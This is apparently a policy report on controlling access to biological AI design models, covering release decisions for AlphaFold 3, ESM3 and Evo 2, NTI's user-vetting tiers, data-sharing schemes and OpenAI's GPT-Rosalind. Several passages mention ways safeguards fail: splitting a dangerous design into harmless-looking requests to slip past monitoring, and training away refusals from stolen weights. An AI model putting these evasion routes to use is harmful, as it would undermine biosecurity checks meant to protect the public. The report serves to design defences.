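| First release | June 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Open at first | Code and weights of a small version | Pseudocode only | Weights, code and training data |
| Closed at first | Weights of the larger versions | Code and weights | No part of the trained model |
| Stated reason for closure | None | Research access balanced against commercial interests | Not applicable |
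| Advice on safety | Outside reviewers who had access to the open version | More than 50 outside experts | Researchers who were part of the project |
| Later history | The same team released newer open models in June 2026 | Code public and weights available to approved academics from November 2024 | More than 100,000 downloads from one site by March 2026 |

Closing AlphaFold 3 limited some scientists more than others. Dunbrack told GEN that the website worked reasonably well for a cell biologist with a question about one or two proteins. It was of little use to someone developing new methods, who might need thousands of predictions. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, other scientists used its code to build versions for particular types of protein and tools that were easier to use.

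AlQuraishi was more concerned about losing the chance to study the model. Many researchers had examined when AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed, and his group had used OpenFold to test how well such a model predicts shapes missing from its training data. Proteins contain coils called alpha helices and flat arrangements called beta sheets. A model trained only on helices could still predict the rough geometry of sheets. A comparable experiment on AlphaFold 3 would require retraining it, which the website did not allow.

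Evo 2 gives some idea of what scientists do with a model that is released in full. One group compressed it into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of about 500. Other researchers applied Evo 2 to the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals. Much of this genetics work uses the model to score mutations, which an API could support. Arc reports more than eight million API requests for two versions of Evo 2 on the Hugging Face platform. One user can make thousands of requests, so this figure doesn't show how many scientists found an API sufficient, but hosted access evidently met a good deal of the demand.

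It is harder to judge whether closure made anyone safer. DeepMind never identified a dangerous ability that it meant to restrict by limiting AlphaFold 3 to a website, so withholding the weights for six months had a visible downside and no demonstrated security benefit. The case for closure may be better for the larger versions of ESM3, because they were apparently trained with the viral data included. But without published tests of what those versions can do with viruses, outsiders cannot say how much risk the API prevented.

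### What a common baseline would have changed

Under the specimen baseline in the previous section, EvolutionaryScale would have had to test the larger ESM3 models as well as the small one, and to decide beforehand which results would keep the weights closed. It might well have made the same release decisions. But scientists would have known whether the API was a safety measure, and the company would have had a reason to reconsider once comparable open models appeared.

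EvolutionaryScale's release also suggests an approach that a consortium could adopt, in which a member publishes a version trained without hazardous data and offers a version trained on all the data to verified users through an API. Most biologists would lose very little, judging by the scores for non-viral proteins, and vaccine researchers could still use the full version to work on viral proteins. The drawback is that the model must be trained twice, which is affordable when it is small, but few academic groups could pay to do this with a very large model.

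For AlphaFold 3, a baseline would have changed DeepMind's explanation of its release decision more than the decision itself. If the tests had found no capability of concern, the consortium would have had no safety reason to keep the model closed. DeepMind could still have withheld the weights to protect its business, because a baseline sets minimum precautions and does not require openness. A consortium could, however, require members to say publicly whether they closed a model for safety or commercial reasons, and to let peer reviewers run closed models in confidence. Dunbrack, as a reviewer, could then have checked the paper's claims without the weights being published.

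Evo 2 is the hardest of the three to judge. Its data exclusion and red-teaming results would probably have satisfied reviewers who considered only the model as Arc planned to release it. Under the specimen baseline, reviewers would also have to consider what the model could do after others had adapted it. Arc could have tested this with a small phage experiment before publishing the weights, with reviewers deciding in advance how many working designs would be too many. Nobody has set such a limit, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether 16 successes in 285 attempts should have stopped the release of a model with so many other uses.

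Reviewers could also have taken a middle course by delaying the release for a fixed purpose. Trump and colleagues call such a delay an "embargo window". They want a named capability to trigger it, and they want it to end when specified work is finished, such as an independent audit or an update to DNA screening. They also warn that a developer could use the delay to protect its commercial advantage. AlphaFold 3's six-month delay was not tied to a named danger or to the completion of any defensive task. For Evo 2, a consortium could have used a six-month delay to let DNA suppliers test their screening software against the model's designs.

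## Access through an API: the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework

Google DeepMind checked academic affiliations before sharing AlphaFold 3's weights, and EvolutionaryScale chose the first users of its ESM3 API, but each company wrote its own rules. In January 2026, Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello of the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed rules that any developer could use. Under their managed access framework, a developer rates a model's risk and looks up who may use it and in what form. A consortium could adopt these rules with few changes. Paying for the servers and staff would be harder, and some researchers doubt that current models justify the expense.

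In 2024, NTI had recommended pilot projects on managed access. To write the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people in six organizations who controlled access to biological data and tools or were thinking of doing so. They then consulted 15 more experts and held an online workshop in September 2025. The contributors included Rivera, who published a case against managed access that month.

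### Rating a model's risk

Developers begin by considering how someone might misuse the model. Carter and Butchello list possible misuses for eight types of tool, adapted from the Global Risk Index. For instance, a protein-engineering tool might help someone make a toxin more harmful, and a genome-design tool might help someone get a pathogen's DNA past screening.

Three other factors can raise the rating. A model deserves more caution if its developers trained or tested it on new laboratory data, if it can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if its abilities extend to many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello give an example for each level:

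- Level 1 (very low): a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- Level 2 (low): a general model trained on a wide variety of proteins or genomes, without laboratory tests to confirm its results.
- Level 3 (medium): a model that designs versions of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, that can escape existing immunity. It is unlikely to work for other viruses.
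- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory measurements of what different variants do.

AlphaFold 3 would probably belong at level 1, because it predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. Evo 2 resembled the level 2 example when it came out. Its rating might have risen after researchers built working bacteriophages from its designs, but by then anyone could download the weights. A developer who plans to publish weights should therefore consider what later laboratory work is likely to confirm.

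Assigning the levels takes a lot of judgment. A thorough assessment would need experts on how weapons programs work and on who might attempt an attack, and most developers don't have access to them. Carter and Butchello offer their ratings as a starting point for those developers, but two careful teams could rate the same model differently. In February 2026, Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI, wrote that the organization would next define the risk tiers more clearly. A consortium that started before NTI did so would have to settle borderline cases itself.

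### Matching users to models

The framework has three increasingly strict checks on users. In the basic check, the host confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for the user's connection to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools.

A researcher check requires stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or government identification. The host also looks for evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community and has a reason to use the tool. The applicant must also complete a course on preventing misuse if a suitable one exists.

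For a project check, the host also examines the plans for a specific project that requires the tool. It may ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the work.

The check on a user depends on the model's risk level and on whether the user wants API access or the full model (its code, training data and weights).

| Risk level | Use through an API | Copy of the full model |
|---|---|---|
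| 1 | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| 2 | Open to anyone | Basic check |
| 3 | Basic check | Researcher check |
| 4 | Researcher check | Project check |

Above level 1, an API user faces the same check as someone who wants a full copy of a model one level lower. The host can check API users less strictly because it keeps control of the model and can respond if something looks wrong. Every level allows some outsiders access, so a developer who considered a model too dangerous for any outsider would have to go beyond the framework.

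Carter and Butchello based the stricter checks on those DNA suppliers use when a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. The suppliers often go further, asking for proof that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Lighter checks make sense for an API but are harder to defend for the weights of a level 4 model, which the host cannot take back. A consortium could reasonably require the biosafety officer's signature before releasing those weights.

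### One request from application to log

Suppose Ama Mensah, a virologist at a university in Ghana, is designing a vaccine against a dangerous virus. A consortium member hosts a level 4 model that predicts how mutations change that virus, and Mensah wants to know which mutations would let the virus escape her vaccine.

Mensah applies for API access from her university email address. The host's software confirms the address, but nobody on the staff knows the university, so an employee looks it up, speaks to her by video and finds her published papers. She explains what she wants to predict and takes a short course on preventing misuse. She does not have to show a grant, because at level 4 only people who want the full model need a documented project.

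The host opens an account for her. She submits 300 mutated sequences and receives a score for each one. The host logs the account, the time, the sequences and the scores.

Two weeks later, her account sends 50,000 sequences in one night. The host's software flags the jump, and an employee pauses the account and calls her. A student in her laboratory had written a program to test mutations in pairs. This fits the purpose she gave, so the host restores her access with a daily limit. If she had been unable to explain the requests, the host could have closed the account, and she would have had no copy of the model to keep using.

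Mensah later wants to fine-tune the model on her own antibody measurements. If the API does not allow this, she must apply for the full model. The host then asks for her grant documents and speaks to a colleague about the project. If the host approves the request, she signs a license that forbids her to pass the model on. Once she has the model, the host can no longer see what she does with it.

### What the host gains and the user loses

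Because a biological design model cannot refuse a request, Chan and colleagues expect safety to depend mostly on controls outside the model, such as verifying users and logging their requests. Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that monitoring the number and pattern of a user's requests would be enough to reveal unusual behavior.

A host can also screen requests. It might flag a user of a general-purpose tool who asks for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, then refuse or ask for an explanation. But a user could split a dangerous design into requests that each look harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a research prototype, based partly on NTI's recommendations, that tracks requests across a session to catch this. The prototype's developers consider such monitoring necessary but not sufficient, because requests disguised in a new way could still get through.

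In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose design records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They consider the necessary technology mature and identify three greater obstacles: no organization is set up to run a shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have little capacity to review the records and act on them. The records would also contain unpublished research, so users would need to trust whoever could read them.

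Some people interviewed for NTI's framework hoped that an API with basic checks would keep out chatbots and other automated users. That aim already looks dated. In June 2026, R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners* reported that AI agents had become the main way chemists and protein engineers at the model developer Boltz ran the company's own models. A host that blocked all agents would shut out many legitimate scientists. Linking each agent to a verified person responsible for its requests would be more practical.

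The host's control over the model creates problems for users. Researchers without a model's weights and code have trouble adapting it or checking its developer's claims, as the dispute over AlphaFold 3 showed. Rivera points out that they also cannot easily connect it to other software. If the host updates or retires the model, outside researchers cannot repeat earlier results.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge most of these drawbacks. They want hosts, whenever possible, to treat peer review, reproducibility and further development as legitimate reasons for requesting the full model. Reviewers and methods developers could then obtain it, though at level 4 only after a project check.

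### Between an API and a download

Some APIs let users fine-tune a model on their own data without access to its weights. Mensah could have used one for her antibody measurements while the host continued to monitor her work. The host would need to check that the fine-tuning did not give the model a dangerous ability.

Researchers could also work with the weights on protected computers that block copying. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for hazardous data, with verified users, continuous monitoring, and checks on whatever leaves the system. For models, this would allow inspection and fine-tuning that an ordinary API prevents, but researchers would be limited to the computers and software that the host provides.

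Developers can also set different rules for the code, the training data and the weights. Other scientists may be able to judge a new method from the code alone. A developer might publish both the code and the data if training cost so much that few people could reproduce the model. Withholding only the weights would offer little protection for a model as cheap to train as RoseTTAFold.

Once a model leaves the host, the license is the main remaining control. For level 2 models, Carter and Butchello want licenses that allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. Licenses for levels 3 and 4 would forbid sharing, and the developer could require a signature instead of a click on "I agree". A license gives the developer grounds to act against someone who breaks it, but not a way to recover a leaked copy. No standard license for biological AI tools exists, and smaller organizations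 told NTI that legal fees were a significant cost. A consortium could write one license for all its members.

One US national laboratory restricts access more tightly than any tier in the framework. It has a detailed model of how epidemics might spread through the American population, which it runs only when federal agencies ask, and it briefs them on the results. This keeps the model very secure, but the laboratory has found few journals that will publish results from a model nobody else can examine.

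### Letting the university vouch

In NTI's framework, the host judges each user. *Know Your Scientist*, a proposal by Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton, would give much of that work to the user's employer. It borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to verify customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Its three tiers are layers of protection that all apply to the same user, unlike the risk levels in NTI's framework.

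In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution. The institution confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the intended use. The host decides which institutions to trust, and asks more of them when the model is riskier. The host might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, whether it receives federal research funding, and how well it has followed the rules before. Hosts would also reject anyone convicted under biological weapons laws and anyone on certain US government lists of sanctioned or restricted parties.

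In the second tier, software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. Feldman and colleagues concede that this can miss new designs, so they want people to interpret each alert in light of the user's stated purpose. Viral sequences would be unsurprising from someone developing an influenza vaccine but would prompt questions if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the structures that supply energy to cells.

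The third tier covers patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated alerts or use that drifts from the declared project. A person would always review the evidence before the host suspended anyone. The host and the researcher's institution would investigate together, because the host can see what the model is doing and the institution knows the researcher's other work.

This arrangement gives universities a reason to vet users carefully, because the host can cut off everyone at an institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause problems. Feldman and colleagues also propose a shared registry of users and institutions that have lost access, to keep them from moving to another host. The registry would list only defined violations, such as a confirmed false statement. It would still raise the competition-law questions that apply to DNA suppliers' shared reports, and someone listed by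 mistake could lose access to many tools at once. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, but a consortium that ran a shared registry would need a shared appeals process.

Institutional vouching could fail if a hostile government set up a false research institute or a real scientist misused their credentials. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous biology requests, adds that users may share their credentials and that verifying intent is much harder than verifying identity. It also notes that nobody has systematically used institution-based verification for AI biosecurity, although related fields have. The two proposals would work well together in a consortium. Universities could vouch for their own staff, which would save hosts from repeating checks, and NTI's risk levels would determine when vouching was enough.

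### Why Rivera objects

Rivera set out the case against managed access in a piece for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a US nonprofit that supports research in the field. The most immediate problem is that most academic groups could not afford to build an API, maintain it and verify its users, and they would be unlikely to get extra money or staff to do so.

The smaller organizations NTI interviewed mentioned the cost of cloud computing, legal fees and the staff time needed to verify users. Even a simple registration system for a level 2 model could be hard to maintain in a laboratory whose members leave every few years. Interviewees at the national laboratories, by contrast, were confident they had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle if each laboratory has to host its own model, but a much smaller one if a large institution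 hosts it.

Rivera also doubts that model developers are the right people to judge users. Their work on proteins and algorithms doesn't prepare them to decide who is trustworthy. Rivera worries that developers' decisions could make access to scientific tools more unequal.

Because experts had not clearly defined the threats from biological design models, Rivera did not think these burdens were justified in 2025.

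NTI's tiers partly address this objection because they leave level 1 models completely open and let anyone use level 2 models through an API. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels.

The tiers are stricter for people who want to download weights. Large general models resemble the level 2 example, so the developers of Evo 2 would have had to check affiliations before letting anyone download it. That would be a real change for a field used to anonymous downloads, but it need not take much work. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already lets developers require registration and acceptance of a license. Checking affiliations would take more work than that, but far less than running an API.

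Rivera's objection is strongest for small laboratories with models at level 3 or 4, because they would face the most demanding checks and could least afford them. If a consortium required closed release without offering these laboratories a host, they would have a good reason not to join.

### Hosting that laboratories could share

To address the cost, Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models for academic groups, with government funding. The laboratories have powerful computers and long experience of protecting classified research, and they could give users different levels of access according to their institution and stated purpose. Rivera wants these facilities to be ready for the riskier models expected in the near to medium term. NTI likewise wants funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and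 its disagreement with Rivera about hosting is mainly over timing.

One large host could verify users more consistently than dozens of laboratories. The US National Institutes of Health shares genomes and medical records through its All of Us Research Program, which Rivera cites as a good model for sensitive data. A researcher's institution signs a contract accepting responsibility for its researchers, who then take training, pass an examination and agree to a code of conduct. They describe each new project but apply for access only once, which is why Rivera calls this a "passport" model.

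A passport that every consortium member accepted would save much repeated work, because Mensah could show it to several hosts and each would need to ask only about her new project. But every host would also accept a passport issued in error, so members would need a quick way to cancel one.

Some people told NTI that a US government host might make it hard for foreign scientists and developers to take part. One interviewee said that researchers may hesitate to identify themselves if they fear that their interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. A consortium with members in several countries would probably need several hosts that follow the same rules, with at least one outside the United States.

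Hosts could also come from existing scientific communities. A funder that supports a group of laboratories already knows who works in them, which makes verification easier. One person who advised NTI suggested that journals support platforms for the models they publish. Companies could also host models and charge users. Boltz put two new models behind a usage-priced API in June 2026, according to R&D World. Fees cover the cost of hosting without a grant, but some researchers cannot pay them.

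### Researchers in poorer institutions and countries

An API can make a model available to more people than open weights do. Someone who downloads a large model needs expensive computers and enough programming skill to run it. A biologist with an ordinary laptop can use the same model through a well-designed API. NTI's interviewees pointed to Galaxy, an online collection of bioinformatics tools, as an example of how hosting can widen access.

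Verification can undo that advantage. Hosts tend to look for signs of legitimacy such as publications, conference talks and a well-known employer. Established scientists at rich universities acquire these easily, but a capable researcher at a new institute in a poor country may have few of them. The criteria suggested in *Know Your Scientist* could make the problem worse, because a foreign university with no US federal grants and no formal biosafety committee would have less to show a host. Its researchers could ask a trusted institution to sponsor them, but they would then depend on a partner that might lose its own access if something went wrong.

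Restricted data raises the same concern. In early 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed limits on access to a narrow range of pathogen data. The paper setting out these limits, as quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), also called for governments to ensure that they do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations.

Carter and Butchello would let a host accept a reasonable explanation when an applicant lacks the usual credentials, and one interviewee wanted people, not automated systems, to make these decisions. Human reviewers take time, however, and may be prejudiced. A large host could reduce both problems by employing reviewers from several regions, publishing how many applicants it rejects from each region, and letting rejected applicants appeal to a different reviewer. Access would also have to be free or cheap, or verification would do little for the researchers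 it was meant to include.

### Who has adopted it

No developer appears to have announced that it follows NTI's framework in full. CEPI, a vaccine funder, comes closest. Its Pandemic Preparedness Engine is meant to help scientists develop vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat, and users who want its riskier data and tools will have to pass stricter verification. Carter helped design this system as a consultant to CEPI and co-wrote CEPI's account of it, so the system's similarity to the framework is not independent evidence that the framework works.

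No one has tested CEPI's approach in regular use either. Technical development of the platform is only beginning, and CEPI's *Securing The Pandemic Preparedness Engine* explains that CEPI and Sentinel Bio are deliberately designing the access rules before the platform operates. The platform will also need to protect clinical records, human genomes and companies' confidential data, so many of its users will sign contracts anyway. Biosecurity checks will therefore add less work than they would for a university laboratory that shares a single model.

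CEPI has taken the problem of fair access further than most. Cherian and Hebbeler promise that scientists can use its AI tools whether they work in Korea, Rwanda or the United States. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office discussed the platform at a workshop in Nairobi. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local circumstances, with representative and transparent oversight. CEPI also wants to define clear, objective criteria in advance. These aims are in tension, because a rule that treats every applicant identically cannot allow for a university with unusual circumstances. Any consortium with international members can learn from how CEPI resolves this.

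Other efforts are at an earlier stage. At the framework's launch, NTI planned to explore building a demonstration platform with technical partners. The BioFirewall prototype can assign access based on a design's risk and a user's legitimacy, but it has only a connection point for identity verification, and someone else would have to supply the verification service. One unnamed funder and developer told NTI that it was considering offering some of its models through APIs, requiring academic credentials and creating separate tiers for people who need the code or data.

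Managed access is more widely used than the framework. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want their most advanced capabilities. These companies have servers, security staff and paying customers, which most academic developers of biological design models lack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organization's research on AI and biotechnology, treats managed access as one of several defenses, alongside DNA screening, early detection of misuse and a rapid response to attacks. She advises assuming that someone will find a way around any one of these defenses.

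## Sharing restricted data and models with approved institutions

Some researchers can't do their work through an API and need the data, code or weights themselves. Under NTI's framework, a host could give them even a level 4 model after checking the project, but each host would still run its own checks. Three arrangements show how restricted material can reach vetted people. The nonprofit IBBIS shares the data and code from a sensitive paper, CEPI is planning access rules for its vaccine platform, and the US All of Us Research Program lets a researcher start many projects after a single approval. None of the three has yet shared the weights of a high-risk biological design model, which would be harder to control than anything they have shared so far.

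### Data and code from a sensitive paper

In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. Suppliers had already updated their software, but the team still wanted to withhold some details. *Science* rejected the first submission as too vague to reproduce, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, then worked with IBBIS on a compromise in which the journal would publish the paper and IBBIS would hold the most sensitive material and decide who could have it.

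To choose what to restrict, the team asked what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would add to the risk that open-source design tools already posed. This comparison let the team restore much of the information it had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Tessa Alexanian, then at IBBIS, described the three restricted tiers in a Microsoft podcast. The first contains the redesigned protein sequences, the second adds a record of which sequences the screening software caught, and the third contains the code that produced the results.

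A researcher who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) explains that successful applicants must then sign a usage agreement, which includes a promise not to disclose what they receive.

Alexanian's team borrowed from the customer checks that DNA suppliers use and focused on what should disqualify an applicant. Most people should qualify if they have a reason to use the data and either belong to a recognizable institution or can explain why they don't. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake.

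This arrangement takes the decision away from the people who produced the research. A developer that vets its own applicants may be tempted to refuse a competitor or a critic. Google DeepMind's conditions for AlphaFold 3 protected its market. A consortium could avoid suspicion of such motives by having an outside committee decide who receives a member's model weights.

Horvitz's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material permanently. Microsoft has not said how large the endowment is. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, it takes $2.5 million to cover one employee who costs $100,000 a year. An endowment suits a fixed set of files, but a consortium would keep adding models and applicants, so it would probably also need regular grants or membership fees.

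The agreement with IBBIS allows the limits to be relaxed when the risks subside, and allows another trusted organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. The sequences may become safe to publish fairly soon, because they are less useful for evading screening once suppliers' software can recognize them. It's harder to predict how the risk from a model's weights will change. Restricting them achieves less once equally capable open models appear, but the model could also become more dangerous as laboratory work gets easier. A consortium should therefore set a date to review each restriction, without assuming it will be lifted.

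Once an approved researcher has the files, the signed agreement is the main protection. Microsoft describes no inspections or progress reports. There appears to be no public count of applications or refusals, so outsiders can't judge how quickly or fairly the committee works.

Wittmann recalled that the team expanded its study within months but then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how. Others should be able to move faster by copying the arrangement. Alexanian said that IBBIS was already discussing a similar process with other people who held sensitive data on AI and biology.

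### CEPI's plans for a shared vaccine platform

CEPI faces a more complicated task with its Pandemic Preparedness Engine because the platform's contents will keep changing. The platform is meant to support vaccine development from the first detection of a pathogen to the application for regulatory approval. AI agents would assist its users, who would include researchers, public health officials, vaccine manufacturers, and the people who supply its data and tools.

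CEPI intends to sort both data and biological AI tools into tiers by how easily someone could misuse them. Covering both makes sense because if the rules applied only to tools, someone could take sensitive pathogen data from the platform and use it to fine-tune an open model elsewhere.

CEPI expects the contracts that will protect the platform's medical and commercial data to provide biosecurity assurances too. A consortium could similarly rely on its members' existing data agreements with a university, though it would have to check that an agreement written for privacy also forbids dangerous uses.

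So far, CEPI has mostly done design work. It has made biosecurity part of its strategy for 2027 to 2031 and is working with RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the platform. The access tiers, the criteria for users and the body that would oversee decisions are still only planned. CEPI also proposes a federated data architecture, which would let data stay in separate places instead of moving to a central store, and an AI agent that would monitor the system and flag possible risks. CEPI expects the details to change.

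A two-week check on a researcher would be a problem for the platform, though not for IBBIS, because it could use up 14 of the 100 days CEPI allows for developing a vaccine. CEPI could avoid that delay by approving likely users before an outbreak, as long as the approval still applied when they started a new project.

### The All of Us passport

All of Us already approves researchers separately from projects, through what it calls a data passport. Once an institution has signed for its staff and a researcher has met the training and conduct requirements, the researcher can begin each new project by describing it.

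The passport saves work because most of what a reviewer checks stays the same from one project to the next. A virologist who starts a second study usually has the same identity, employer and training as before.

Other data programs repeat more of the process. ImmPort, a US immunology database, uses common login services to confirm a researcher's identity but requires a separate request for each controlled study. For each request, the researcher states an affiliation and intended use, signs an agreement and waits for that study's committee to decide. Separate committees can judge the risks of each dataset more closely, but they spend time confirming facts that another committee may have already confirmed.

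The institution's signature matters because a university has more to lose than a single researcher and can discipline its staff. NIH also requires an institutional signature for some data outside All of Us. The parties to one agreement for restricted genomic data are NIH, the lead researcher, and the researcher's home institution, represented by an official authorized to sign for it (NIH, 2026). A consortium could require the institution to sign for model weights too, so that a researcher could not accept the conditions alone by clicking a button.

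All of Us can approve people broadly because it keeps control of the records. Researchers analyze them in the program's own online workspace and may not download individual participants' data. If a project looks improper, the program can suspend the account. A consortium could treat API users in much the same way, but it would need to examine a project before sharing a high-risk model's weights.

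| | IBBIS | Pandemic Preparedness Engine (planned) | All of Us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | A committee of biosecurity experts | Not yet settled | The institution vouches for its staff, and the program grants access |
| On what criteria? | Identity, affiliation and intended use | Stricter checks for riskier data and tools | Training, a test and a code of conduct |
| Under what contract? | A usage agreement with a promise of non-disclosure | Legal agreements with users who need full access | An agreement with the institution |
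| What oversight follows? | Mainly the terms of the agreement | Possibly an AI agent that flags risks | Control of the workspace and a description of each project |
| Who pays? | An endowment from the paper's team | CEPI, working with Sentinel Bio | The US government funds the program |

### Making one member's approval count with another

All of Us issues a passport for its own data, so it doesn't have to rely on another organization's judgment. Consortium members would have to rely on each other's judgment to avoid checking the same people repeatedly. Suppose a member university in Brazil has approved Ama Mensah, the Ghanaian vaccine researcher from the earlier example, and she now wants to use a model hosted by a company in Japan. The company would need to know what the university checked, when it checked and what level of risk the approval covers.

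*Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* divides a decision on access into who makes it, who may use the data for which purposes, and how much access they get. It also raises the questions of who sets the necessary qualifications and who confirms that an applicant has them. Members of a consortium would have to answer all these questions the same way before they could safely rely on one another. If one member's "verified researcher" had shown a passport and a grant while another's had only confirmed a university email address, a host would learn very little from the label.

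SecureDNA, a system for screening DNA orders, has a technical design that members could adapt. Some suppliers currently contact a customer's biosafety office to ask whether the customer may work with a controlled organism. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes how an "exemption token" can replace that call:

1. A researcher asks the local biosafety officer for permission to order DNA from a particular organism, gene or set of sequences.
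2. The officer approves the request with a security key and a certificate from a higher authority, such as a national biosafety body.
3. The researcher attaches the resulting token to an order. The screening system ignores matches to the permitted sequences, but only in requests from that researcher.

The supplier can trust the token without knowing the biosafety officer, because the certificate shows who authorized the officer to approve requests. Someone approved to order genes from one virus cannot use the token to order genes from another.

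A consortium could take the place of the higher authority. It would certify institutions that meet its standard, and those institutions would certify their own researchers for a stated purpose and level of risk. Each host could still decide who used its models, and no central office would license releases. But somebody would have to maintain the list of certified institutions and remove those that stopped meeting the standard.

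Under mutual recognition, an applicant whom a careful member would reject can apply to a lenient one, and every other member then accepts the result. Members could guard against this by re-examining a random sample of one another's approvals each year and refusing new approvals from an institution whose records were poor. A host should also keep the right to refuse an approved person if it explains why, as IBBIS does. This right would matter most for level 4 weights, which the host cannot take back.

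Approvals would also need an expiry date. A university can vouch for a doctoral student only while the student works there, so it would have to notify the consortium promptly when the student leaves. Many small companies lack a biosafety committee or an office that could handle approvals. *Know Your Scientist* suggests that an established research institution could sponsor them and take responsibility for their use. Few universities would want to sponsor a company they barely knew, so the consortium might have to review small companies directly.

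Even careful members can miss a risk if each looks only at its own material. In a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) argues that access controls on US biological data now need coordination because AI models can combine information from several repositories. Access to models needs the same coordination. One member might reasonably give a researcher the weights of a general protein model, while another gives the same person data on how a virus escapes antibodies. The researcher could then fine-tune the model on the data and produce something neither member would have released. To notice this, members would need a shared record of who holds which high-risk data and weights. The record would reveal something about people's unpublished work, so only a few reviewers should be able to read it.

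### After the weights leave the host

Approved sharing has a clear advantage over open weights because the host knows who has copies and has a contract with their institutions. But if the host cancels Mensah's approval, it can only ask her university to delete the weights, and it cannot reliably confirm that every copy is gone.

Recipients often want the weights so that they can change the model. Researchers have fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, which its developers had left out of the training data. The altered model predicted better than the original which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. A host's tests may therefore not reflect what a recipient's model can do a few months later. The license should cover altered versions as well as the original, and require the recipient to repeat the agreed tests after any fine-tuning that could add a capability of concern.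 The host would still depend on the recipient to report the results honestly.

Every additional copy is also another target for theft. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each institution holding the weights has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year, and that the leaks are independent. With one institution, the chance of a leak over five years is about 5%. With 20 institutions, it is

1 − 0.99^(20 × 5) ≈ 63%.

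Nobody knows the true rate, and good security would lower it, but the calculation shows how quickly a small risk grows when many institutions hold the same file. Reviewing each institution separately would miss this combined risk, because each of the 20 might look safe enough. A consortium could limit the number of copies of each high-risk model and give researchers access on protected computers when their projects can run there.

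## AI companies' vetted access to biology models in 2026

The largest AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models private, which avoids the problem of leaked copies, and decide which outsiders may use the models for biology. In 2026 OpenAI opened a life sciences model to organizations it had vetted, and Anthropic kept some biology abilities of its most capable model out of general use. Google DeepMind said it would look to give a new British laboratory special access to its models. The companies have money and staff that a consortium of universities would lack, but each decides alone who qualifies.

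### General models that do biology

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a general language model adapted to biology, not a biological design model such as ESM3. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as "incrementally trained from GPT-5.5", then OpenAI's main model. The two models had comparable abilities outside biology.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on October 30. It has the same weights as the general model GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed only which questions the model answers and who may use it. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, compared with 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

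These models raise the same access question as biological design models because they can help a user reach the same result. GPT-Rosalind can coordinate specialized tools, including protein-design software, so a user needs less skill to work with them. General models have also begun to design proteins themselves. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models could design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, although specialized models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. The models were still clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. These are the company's own results, but if they hold up, a consortium that covered only specialized models would miss some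 models capable of designing proteins.

OpenAI can offer two levels of access from one set of weights, without training a second, filtered model, because a general model can refuse requests. The drawback is that the general model has all the approved version's biology abilities, so an intruder who stole GPT-6 Astra's weights would get them and could probably train away the refusals.

OpenAI tries to estimate the ability that refusals hide by counting every refusal as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score on the knowledge test from 78.3% to 85.0%, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability, one level below "Critical". With the same adjustment, the model passes the High threshold in three of four biological evaluations. The method may overstate what a model knows, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. A consortium could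 still use it for any model that refuses part of a test, because overestimating capability is the more cautious error.

### How OpenAI admits an organization

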